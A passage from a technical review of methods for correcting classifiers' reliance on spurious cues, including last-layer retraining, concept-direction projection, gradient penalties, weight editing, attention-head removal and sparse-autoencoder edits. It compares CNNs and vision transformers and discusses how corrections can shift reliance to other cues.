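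Retraining more of the network on so few images is risky. On Waterbirds, refitting the last two layers did as well as refitting only the last, at 93.1%. Refitting the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and training every layer from scratch gave 35.6%.

Labelling the balanced set takes more work than its size suggests. On Waterbirds, the set needs 133 waterbirds on land, which were easy to obtain because Sagawa and colleagues gave the validation set equal numbers of each background. In a collection with the training set's proportions, only 5% of waterbirds are on land, so someone would have to check the backgrounds of about 2,600 waterbirds to find 133. On CelebA, the 182 blond men in the validation set come from nearly 20,000 portraits.

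The same images must also be used to choose $C$. The usual procedure fits on half of them and tests on the other half, which leaves 66 or 67 waterbirds on land for the test. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is almost 4 points, so the choice between similar values of $C$ is partly luck.

There are cheaper substitutes for group labels. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) includes a version that balances only the classes. Its worst-group accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the original training had balanced the classes too. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Hill and colleagues also examine, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

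$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ compensates for the size of the class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to favour the model's mistakes. With $\gamma = 4$, an image to which the model gave a probability of 0.10 counts 30 times as much as one of the same class at 0.95.

Hill and colleagues conclude that both methods work mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. AFR can do this because a model that relies on the background is most often wrong on the minority groups. It would be less effective if the model's mistakes were mostly on blurred or mislabeled pictures. Full DFR still performs best, so group labels are worth collecting when someone knows the cue and can find enough exceptions to it.

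## Removing a cue from inside the network

Some methods change a network's features, penalise the use of certain pixels, or switch off individual components such as attention heads, rather than reweighting the features in the last layer. Most of them need examples with and without the cue instead of a group-balanced dataset. They can also remove information that the model needs.

### Finding a concept direction

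To find a concept direction, researchers pass images with and without the cue through the network and record the activations $a(x)$ at one layer. They can then fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as the direction. An alternative, the Pattern-CAV (CAV stands for concept activation vector), uses the covariance between the activations and a label $t$ that is 1 for images with the cue and 0 for the others:

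$$h=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i)-\bar a\big)\big(t_i-\bar t\big).$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of $t$, and the bars denote averages. Because $t$ has only two values, $h$ is the average activation with the cue minus the average without it.

The two directions can differ greatly. Suppose a layer has two units, where the first equals the cue plus the image's brightness and the second equals the brightness alone. A classifier detects the cue best by subtracting the second unit from the first, which gives the direction $(1,-1)$. But adding the cue to an image changes only the first unit, so the direction to remove is $(1,0)$. The difference between averages gives that direction if the two sets of images have the same average brightness. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) recommends classifier weights for finding more images with the cue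 and Pattern-CAVs for removing it.

*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of direction with the change in a ResNet-18's activations when an object was added to images. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For a green box in artificial pictures of birds, the Pattern-CAV scored 0.82 and the classifier weights 0.10. For light reflections in photographs of skin, the scores were 0.62 and 0.34.

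Those directions came from pairs of images that differed only in the cue. With ordinary images from the dataset, the Pattern-CAV's scores fell to 0.56 and 0.47. If a cue appears mostly in one class, the averages for images with and without it also differ in that class's legitimate features, so the direction partly represents the class.

### Projection and gradient penalties

The ClArC methods (class artifact compensation) use a concept direction in several ways. Let $v$ be the direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ the average activation of images without the cue. Plain projection, or P-ClArC, changes the activations while the model is running:

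$$a'=a-v\,v^\top(a-\bar z).$$

Every image then has the same value along $v$, namely the average for images without the cue. This requires no training.

Conditional projection, which Bareeva and colleagues call reactive, makes the same change only when a condition $r(x)$ holds:

$$a'=\begin{cases}a-v\,v^\top(a-\bar z) & \text{if } r(x)=1,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The condition can be that a detector finds the cue, that the model predicts a class associated with it, or both.

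The gradient penalty, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the model with an extra term in the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2 .$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The term in brackets measures how quickly the output changes as the activations move along $h$. Unlike projection, fine-tuning also lets the model learn to use other features instead.

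A penalty on input regions needs no concept direction. The usual version, called "right for the right reasons" (RRR), uses a mask $m$ that marks the cue's pixels in each training image:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big\|m\circ\nabla_x\log f(x)\big\|^2 .$$

This discourages the output from depending on those pixels, no matter which layers and directions their influence passes through. It requires a mask for every image with the cue, and it can't handle a cue such as overall brightness, which has no location.

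### How projection causes collateral damage

An inaccurate direction can make projection harmful even for images without the cue. Consider again the toy classifier with the score $2b+c$, where $b$ stands for the background and $c$ for the bird. The correct direction for the background is $(1,0)$, but suppose the estimate is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its cosine similarity with the correct direction is 0.8, about as good as the best direction that Bareeva and colleagues found. Let $\bar z$ be zero. A waterbird on a blank background has the activations $(0,1)$, and projection changes them to

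$$(0,1)-0.6\,(0.8,\,0.6)=(-0.48,\ 0.64).$$

The score falls from 1 to $2(-0.48)+0.64=-0.32$, so the classifier now answers "landbird" for a picture that it previously got right.

Real directions overlap with useful features too. In the ResNet-18 that Bareeva and colleagues trained on skin lesions, pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis, strongly activated the direction for reflections. The table shows percentage accuracy on images without the cues. The researchers removed ten cues from the bird models and three from the skin models. Conditional projection here required both the cue and an associated class.

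| Images | Network | Uncorrected | Plain projection | Conditional projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 |
| Birds | VGG-16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 |
| Birds | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| Skin lesions | VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

Conditional projection avoids most of the damage by leaving most clean images alone. It does not make the edit more accurate on images that have the cue. On skin images that all had an added reflection, conditional projection raised VGG-16's accuracy only from 20% to 27%, while plain projection raised it to 57%. ResNet-18 stayed at 50% with conditional projection and fell to 45% with plain projection.

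The same edit can also succeed in one CNN and fail in another. In a two-class version of the bird task, some training images of one class had a green box added and were given the other class's label, so the networks learned to misclassify birds with a box. Applying the projection whenever a detector found the box raised ResNet-18's accuracy on such images from 12% to 97%, but lowered VGG-16's from 27% to 3% and EfficientNet-B0's from 6% to 3%. Results from one network are therefore a poor guide to how editable CNNs are in general.

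### Three architectures and five treatments

Pahde and colleagues provide the main comparison between CNNs and a transformer. They fine-tuned a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, all pretrained on ImageNet, after inserting a cue into one class of each dataset:

- a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, in 20% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset;
- a timestamp in 10% of the images of diseased tissue in a dataset of the digestive tract;
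- extra brightness in 10% of the chest X-rays that show an enlarged heart.

They then tested the networks on clean images and on images that all had the cue. The table gives the percentage accuracy on images with the cue, followed by the accuracy on clean images in brackets.

| Network | Correction | Skin, circle | Digestive tract, timestamp | X-ray, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 25 (85) | 67 (97) | 53 (83) |
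| VGG-16 | Plain projection | 58 (42) | 88 (78) | 78 (77) |
| VGG-16 | Conditional projection | 59 (84) | 89 (97) | 78 (83) |
| VGG-16 | Gradient penalty | 64 (82) | 95 (96) | 82 (83) |
| VGG-16 | Input penalty | 73 (82) | 96 (97) | – |
| ResNet-50 | None | 28 (87) | 62 (97) | 44 (81) |
| ResNet-50 | Plain projection | 59 (82) | 92 (83) | 76 (72) |
| ResNet-50 | Conditional projection | 60 (87) | 92 (97) | 76 (81) |
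| ResNet-50 | Gradient penalty | 76 (86) | 96 (97) | 79 (82) |
| ResNet-50 | Input penalty | 51 (84) | 82 (97) | – |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 27 (81) | 42 (93) | 25 (80) |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain projection | 30 (81) | 43 (93) | 32 (80) |
| ViT-B/16 | Conditional projection | 30 (81) | 42 (93) | 32 (80) |
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient penalty | 31 (81) | 42 (93) | 31 (80) |
| ViT-B/16 | Input penalty | 59 (77) | 54 (92) | – |

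The networks lost different amounts of accuracy to the cue, so it helps to compare the share of the loss that each correction recovers:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the accuracies with the cue before and after correction, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the uncorrected network's accuracy on clean images. The gradient penalty recovered 81%, 97% and 95% of the ResNet-50's loss on the three datasets, but only 7%, 0% and 11% of the ViT's.

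The input penalty partly corrected the ViT on both datasets, so the ViT was not resistant to every kind of correction. On the skin images, the penalty recovered 59% of the ViT's loss and 39% of the ResNet-50's, so the ViT was easier to correct there. On the digestive tract images, it recovered 24% of the ViT's loss and 57% of the ResNet-50's.

Projection left the ViT's accuracy on clean images unchanged, but it hardly changed accuracy on images with the cue either, so the result doesn't show that the edit was precise. In the two CNNs, plain projection lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 43 points, and conditional projection restored nearly all of it. But in a one-dimensional CNN for heart recordings, plain projection cut false alarms caused by an inserted noise signal from 43% to 2% without lowering accuracy on clean recordings, which stayed at 96%.

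Pahde and colleagues also used a concept direction to locate the cue's pixels automatically, so the masks for the input penalty need not come from human annotators. On the skin images, VGG-16 reached 73% with both the automatic and the exact masks, while ResNet-50 reached 43% with the automatic masks and 51% with the exact ones.

### Is the ViT less editable, or are the tools weaker?

Projection and the gradient penalty work only if the ViT represents the cue along a direction. To test this, Pahde and colleagues ranked images by their activation along a direction and, separately, by the activation of the best single neuron. The table shows average precision, which is 1 when every image with the cue ranks above every image without it. The results are from the last block of ResNet-50 and the last layer of the ViT.

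| Cue | ResNet-50, direction | ResNet-50, best neuron | ViT, direction | ViT, best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Timestamp | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Ruler | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Pacemaker | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

A linear classifier can still detect most of these cues in the ViT. The last three cues occur naturally in the datasets, and the ViT seldom represents them in a single neuron. But the correction experiments used the first three, for which the ViT's best neuron does nearly as well as the ResNet-50's or only moderately worse. So neither a lack of linear information nor its spread over many neurons explains the failed corrections well.

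A more likely cause is that the direction was inaccurate. After the gradient penalty, the ViT's measured sensitivity along the direction was 0.00 on all three datasets, down from 1.47, 0.45 and 0.38. If the chosen layer feeds directly into a linear classifier with weights $W$, then adding the cue changes an image's class scores by

$$W\big(a(x_{\text{with cue}})-a(x_{\text{without cue}})\big).$$

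Accuracy barely recovered, which suggests that the direction missed most of the cue's effect. If the direction had matched the average change in activations, zero sensitivity would have meant that the cue no longer shifted the average scores, and accuracy should have recovered much of its loss. In the heart recordings, false alarms nearly disappeared under projection, but sensitivity rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10. So sensitivity along an estimated direction is a poor measure of whether an edit has worked.

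The choice of layer may also have put the ViT at a disadvantage. Pahde and colleagues report directions from four depths in each CNN but only from the last layer of the ViT. Depth can matter a great deal, as in VGG-16, where the average precision for pacemakers was 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, offer a reason why a late correction could fail in either type of network. They run a classifier on an image and on a copy without the cue. At layer $l$, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, let the network finish, and compute

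$$W_l=\frac{z(x)-z_l}{z(x)-z(x_{\text{without cue}})},$$

where $z$ is the score of the class originally predicted and $z_l$ is that score after the replacement. A value of 1 means that the replacement removed the cue's whole effect. They report the same sequence across datasets and architectures. The cue's influence first spreads beyond its original location while $W_l$ stays high, and then $W_l$ falls and stays low.

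This pattern arises partly because many ViTs classify from a separate vector called the class token, so replacing the image patches after the last attention layer cannot affect the answer. The test gives a reason to try projection at earlier layers of the ViT, but it doesn't show that late projection must fail, because it replaces activations at a location while projection removes a direction.

Pahde and colleagues chose a gradient penalty strength $\lambda$ between $10^9$ and $5\times10^{12}$ for the ResNet-50 and 10 or 50 for the ViT, apparently the two lowest values they tried. These values are not directly comparable because gradients differ in scale between networks. A stronger penalty on the same direction would probably not have helped the ViT, since its sensitivity to that direction was already zero.

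Earlier results show the same failure in CNNs. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) inserted a short text into one class of skin images and fine-tuned only the last fully connected layers. The table gives percentage accuracy when every test image had the text. CDEP is another input penalty, but it measures a region's contribution differently. Augmentive ClArC adds the concept direction to the activations during fine-tuning to teach the model to ignore it.

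| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 35.6 | 30.2 |
| Plain projection | 19.1 | 34.4 | 29.8 |
| Augmentive ClArC | 21.0 | 45.3 | 79.4 |
| Input penalty (RRR) | 32.4 | 75.7 | 65.9 |
| Input penalty (CDEP) | 18.9 | 59.4 | – |

Plain projection failed in all three CNNs, and in VGG-16 only RRR helped appreciably. Pahde and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning the last layer was not enough for VGG-16 to learn an alternative strategy. In the 2025 experiments, which used different cues, both projection and the gradient penalty worked well on VGG-16. The 2023 directions came from linear classifiers, which may partly explain the earlier failure.

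The ViT's smaller recovery is therefore more likely due to weaker tools than to a less editable architecture, but the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A fairer test would compute directions from paired images at several depths of each network, include the ViT's patch tokens as well as its class token, and use validation images to choose the layer and penalty. If the ViT still recovered much less than the CNNs, its architecture would be a more plausible cause.

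### Rewriting a rule in one layer

Another kind of edit changes the weights of a single layer so that a particular input produces a different output. *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2021) used this to add new associations to classifiers. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels. The edit links the features of wooden wheels to the activations the network normally produces for a car.

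The method treats a layer with weights $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v=Wk$ for each key $k$, where the key is the layer's input. To make the key $k^*$ return a new value $v^*$, it changes the weights to

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top,\qquad C=KK^\top,$$

where the columns of $K$ are the layer's existing keys and $\Lambda$ is a vector to be found. For a purely linear layer the solution is

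$$\Lambda=\frac{v^*-Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

The edit changes the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda\,(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k)$. This change is zero if $k$ and $k^*$ are unrelated after the matrix $C^{-1}$ adjusts for patterns common to many keys, so the edit can leave most other associations intact.

Yang and colleagues use the same edit to remove cues. The key comes from an image with the cue, and the new value is what the network already produces for a copy of that image with the cue removed. They argue that very few examples can be enough because the edit doesn't have to teach the network anything new. Their argument assumes the network trained on images both with and without the cue.

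One experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a logo added to half of the training images in one class. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the "chosen layer" edits, the method picks the layer using a score estimated from the network's gradients, and it may switch to another layer as the edit proceeds.

| Correction | Cleaned images used | All classes | Affected class, no logo | Affected class, with logo |
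|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.0 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| Plain projection | 20 | 88.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Edit of the last layer | 1 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Edit of the chosen layer | 1 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Edit of the chosen layer | 20 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 |

After plain projection, the logo makes a difference of only 0.2 points, but the network has lost most of its ability to recognise the class. Someone who looked only at that difference would think the correction had worked.

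The method also reduced reliance on coloured patches that already appear in some photographs of harmless skin lesions. In an EfficientNet-B4, the patches raised accuracy on harmless lesions by 26 percentage points before the edit and by 1.5 points after an edit using ten cleaned images. Accuracy on harmless lesions without patches hardly changed, falling from 61.5% to 61.0%.

The gain on Waterbirds was smaller. Ten cleaned images raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 62.9% to 69.2% and left overall accuracy at 87.7%. DFR reaches a far higher worst-group accuracy but needs many more labelled images. However, group DRO also scored far lower in the comparison by Yang and colleagues (63.6%) than it did elsewhere, so their training set-up may have been weak.

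They also found that the best layer to edit in a ResNet-18 changed with the dataset and the type of cue. Their score identified the best layer in four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNets. They tested no transformers, but if the best layer varies this much among CNNs, a failed edit at one layer of a ViT is weak evidence that editing another layer would fail too.

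### Removing attention heads from CLIP

The structure of a ViT also provides places to edit that a CNN lacks. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which compute their own relevance weights and add their results to a running total. Apart from a normalisation step, the final image vector is therefore a sum:

$$M(I)=\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}+\text{other terms},$$

where $c_{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. An ordinary ResNet also adds the results of its layers together, but it applies a non-linear function after each addition, so its output doesn't separate so neatly.

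Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this structure to find what each head does. Because CLIP matches images to text, text can also describe a head's output. Their algorithm starts with a large pool of descriptions and picks the one that accounts for the most variation in the head's output across many images. It then removes that variation and repeats. For one head of a large ViT, the top descriptions included "Urban park greenery" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", which suggests that the head represents locations. Other heads specialise in colours, shapes or counting.

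Removing the attention heads associated with the background raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 48% to 73%. This required no training, but someone had to choose which heads to remove based on their descriptions. DFR, which uses labelled images, still achieves much higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

The method can miss part of the cue because it measures only each head's direct contribution to the output. An early layer may pass information about the background to a later head that mostly represents objects. Gandelsman and colleagues found that nearly all of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers, so they examined only those.

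The approach also works in ViTs other than CLIP. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) selected ten components in each model that were associated with location but not with birds, and replaced their outputs with averages. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose significantly in every model tested, and average accuracy rose too. Together with the CLIP result, this is direct evidence that removing internal components can reduce a ViT's reliance on the background.

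Removing an attention head that represents the background may also destroy the model's legitimate ability to recognise places. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) distinguishes attention components that represent the background from those that link the background to a type of bird. Removing the background components lowered accuracy at classifying the background much more than removing the linking components. It is therefore better, where possible, to remove the link and keep the representation of the background.

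### Sparse features in language models and ViTs

A single neuron or attention head often represents several things at once. Sparse autoencoders are small networks meant to separate them. They learn to express a model's activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few active at a time. A sparse feature circuit shows which of these features contribute to the model's answer and how they affect one another.

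In 2024, Marks and colleagues used such circuits in an editing method called SHIFT. The method starts with a classifier that takes a language model's activations as input and has learned a spurious cue. A person inspects the features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions, judges which are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero.

The usual test is Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The task is to identify each person's profession, and the spurious cue is gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes the hardest version, in which gender predicts profession perfectly in the training data. SHIFT can still work there because it relies on a person's judgement instead of training examples that break the correlation. SHIFT reduced the classifier's dependence on gender more than the baselines did, and using autoencoders specialised for the subject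 area raised accuracy on professions by a further 1.7%.

Human judgement is slow and hard to reproduce, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) adds an automatic version. It trains a second classifier to predict the cue and removes the features that contribute most to that classifier's predictions. This requires labels for the cue, so it loses one of SHIFT's main advantages. *SAEBench* (2025) uses an automated form of SHIFT to measure how well different autoencoders separate concepts such as gender and profession. A low score may reflect a poor autoencoder rather than a language model that is hard to edit, so these scores can't rank architectures by editability.

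Similar edits work in ViTs, with moderate gains. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked for spurious features in seven ImageNet classes by examining the circuit for a single image from each. Suppressing those features raised a measure of robustness to these cues from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports that a newer method, which derives circuits from a ViT's weights, removes spurious correlations 11.0% better than earlier methods.

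The choice of layer matters for sparse features too. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) removed features from one layer at a time, using five different autoencoders. On one benchmark, editing layer 5 raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 78.3–80.6%, and editing layer 8 raised it to 81.1–85.6%. Choosing the best of many layers and autoencoders by test score will exaggerate the gain, so the choice requires separate validation images.

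## Checking that a correction has worked

A corrected model can have high worst-group accuracy for the original cue and still be unreliable. It may have switched to another cue, or it may have kept its old features and changed only how its output uses them. Later training may also bring the original cue back.

### When a second cue takes over

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, the dataset of city and country cars, to measure how models switch from one spurious cue to another. Its two spurious cues are the background and a second object beside the car. In the training set, each cue matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the other. Neither cue matches the car in 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%).

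The researchers corrected a ResNet-50 using labels for the background, the object or both. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with groups weighted as in training. It then gives the drop in percentage points when the cues are misleading. "Equal groups" means discarding images until all groups are the same size.

| Correction | Cue labels used | Average accuracy | Lost: background misleads | Lost: object misleads | Lost: both mislead |
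|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Equal groups | background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| New last layer | background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Equal groups | object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| New last layer | object | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
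| New last layer | both | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Every correction for one cue increased the accuracy lost to the other. Accuracy on images where both cues mislead always improved, so someone who looked only at the worst group would have missed the switch to the other cue. For example, with equal groups and background labels, accuracy rose from 28% to 57% on images where both cues mislead but fell from 86% to 56% on images where only the object misleads.

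Retraining the last layer caused the smallest switch, but it also corrected the least. The balanced subset was drawn from the training images, so it could include about 800 images when one cue was labelled but only about 80 when both were.

Methods that infer the cue from a model's early mistakes had the same problem. After one epoch, the uncorrected network's answers matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples an early model gets wrong. When that early model had trained for one epoch, the method reduced the loss from the background and increased the loss from the object. When it had trained for two, the reverse happened.

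Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the switch with a linear model in which each feature has a strength $s$. The model classifies an image correctly when

$$s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{helpful cues}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading cues}}s_j>0 ,$$

where the sums include only cues that the correction has not removed. Suppose the core feature has strength 1.5, the background 2 and the object 1. If the background misleads and the object helps, the total is 0.5 and the answer is right. Removing the object lowers the total to −0.5, so the answer becomes wrong. If both cues mislead, removing the object raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5. The worst case improves while another group loses the cue that had been making up for the misleading background.

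The same thing happened in a ResNet-50 trained on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark added as a second cue. Alavi removed the model's reliance on the background by training on images with randomly replaced backgrounds. Accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the changes were on average in the directions the theory predicts, so the problem is not limited to CNNs.

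### A worked example

In this invented example, a network detects pneumonia in chest scans. In the training data, a metal token and a bright image both usually appear with pneumonia, but the correction targets only the token. The test set has 100 scans of each kind. Accuracy is given as a percentage.

| Label | Token | Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | yes | bright | 98 | 98 |
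| Pneumonia | yes | dark | 92 | 52 |
| Pneumonia | no | bright | 68 | 96 |
| Pneumonia | no | dark | 30 | 48 |
| Healthy | no | dark | 98 | 98 |
| Healthy | no | bright | 90 | 54 |
| Healthy | yes | dark | 70 | 96 |
| Healthy | yes | bright | 32 | 50 |

The accuracy for a label and one cue is the average of the two rows that share them. For pneumonia without a token, for example, accuracy is (68 + 30) / 2 = 49% before the correction and (96 + 48) / 2 = 72% after it.

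| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group by label and token | 49 | 72 |
| Worst group by label and brightness | 61 | 50 |
| Worst of all eight groups | 30 | 48 |
| Average of all eight groups | 72 | 74 |

Only the second measure shows the damage. Before the correction, the token helped the network recognise pneumonia in dark scans with 92% accuracy. Without that help, accuracy falls to 52%. A hospital whose older scanner produces dark scans could be worse off with the corrected model.

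### Watermarks, architecture and pretraining

The second test from Li and colleagues, ImageNet-W, uses a cue that occurs naturally in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation ones do. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points.

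The next table compares pretrained networks. It shows how many points each network loses overall and gains on cartons when the watermark is added, and how many it loses when an object appears on a background from another class. "Linear" means only a final linear layer was fitted to ImageNet.

| Network | Pretraining | Lost: watermark | Gained: cartons | Lost: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last layer refitted | ImageNet labels | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
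| RegNet, a larger CNN | ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 32 | 6.4 |
| RegNet | 1 billion images, fine-tuned | 6.5 | 18 | 7.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 6.7 | 26 | 5.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 6.1 | 34 | 6.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3, without labels, linear | 16.0 | 22 | 7.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Masked images, fine-tuned | 4.6 | 24 | 4.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | Masked images, fine-tuned | 4.4 | 22 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | SWAG, 3.6 billion images, linear | 7.8 | 18 | 10.4 |
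| ViT-B/16 | SWAG, 3.6 billion images, fine-tuned | 5.4 | 24 | 4.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, no training on the task | 4.5 | 12 | 3.7 |

When trained with ImageNet labels, the ViTs lose much less accuracy to the watermark than the CNNs, but differences in training could also explain this. Training with CutMix cuts the original ResNet-50's drop from 26.7 to 14.8 points, and a ViT pretrained with MoCo v3 drops 16. The gain in accuracy on cartons doesn't separate the two families. It is also imprecise, because with only 50 carton photographs, each one changes the accuracy by 2 points.

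Using a larger model helps little in the matched pairs. How the model is adapted can matter more. The ViT pretrained with SWAG loses 10.4 points when backgrounds are misleading if it is used with a linear classifier, and 4.4 points after fine-tuning.

The evidence that a correction makes a model switch to another cue is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. When the researchers retrained a ResNet-50's last layer on repainted images to reduce its reliance on texture, the gain on cartons from the watermark rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs. The overall loss from the watermark barely changed.

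Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the three accuracy losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

The method also worked on both kinds of network, reducing the overall loss from the watermark by 76% in a ResNet-50 and by 46% in a ViT-B/16 pretrained on masked images. The gain on cartons fell by 67% in the ResNet-50 and 75% in the ViT, so which network was easier to correct depends on the measure. The method requires knowing the types of cue beforehand.

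### Cues nobody has listed

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the usual evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids specific known shortcuts. Such an evaluation can miss a large drop in accuracy elsewhere. When Alavi put eight artificial cues into photographs of cats and dogs and corrected a ResNet-18 for four of them, accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four cues were misleading.

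Testing one cue at a time can also fail, because the remaining cues may keep the network's answer the same when one cue changes. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed answers found none of the eight cues, while a test that measured changes in the network's score found all of them. Testers should therefore record scores as well as answers.

### Unchanged features beneath a corrected output

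A correction can improve performance on the worst-performing group without changing what the network has memorised about that group. Zhang and colleagues tested this with membership inference, an attack that uses a model's output to guess whether an example was in its training data.

Their attack trains many extra networks, some with the example and some without it, and checks which set the target model's confidence resembles more. The same networks provide a memorisation score,

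$$d=\frac{|\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}|}{\sigma_{\text{in}}+\sigma_{\text{out}}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of their confidence on the example, with and without it in the training data. A high score means that seeing the example in training made a large difference.

The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) and the percentage of training examples in the most exposed minority group that the attack identified. The attack wrongly flagged about 3% of unseen examples on Waterbirds and 0.1% on the other datasets, so guessing would identify the same percentages of training examples.

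| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 34.3 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| Waterbirds | Examples identified | 30.9 | 31.1 | 33.2 |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 42.7 | 86.1 | 84.0 |
| CelebA | Examples identified | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| MultiNLI | Worst-group accuracy | 61.8 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| MultiNLI | Examples identified | 8.3 | 9.1 | 7.8 |

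Accuracy improved greatly, but the attack worked about as well as before. The Waterbirds figures have standard errors of almost 3 points, so the differences between the three methods on that dataset could easily be noise. The researchers built the attack from networks with standard training, and an attack tailored to the corrected models might identify even more examples.

On Waterbirds, memorisation scores were nearly the same after last-layer retraining as after standard training, which is unsurprising because last-layer retraining doesn't change the feature extractor. Group DRO trains the whole network, and it gave higher memorisation scores for the minority groups than standard training did. Yet its features were almost as similar to those from standard training as the features of two networks trained by the same method are to each other. This comparison measures overall similarity, so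 it could miss a change in a few features that matter for the minority groups.

A correction can succeed by fixing a model's output while leaving its features unchanged. The unchanged features become a problem when someone reuses them or when the training data are private. To test whether an edit has removed a cue from the features, one can fit a new final layer to the original biased data. If the model then relies on the cue as much as before, the features still make the cue easy to use.

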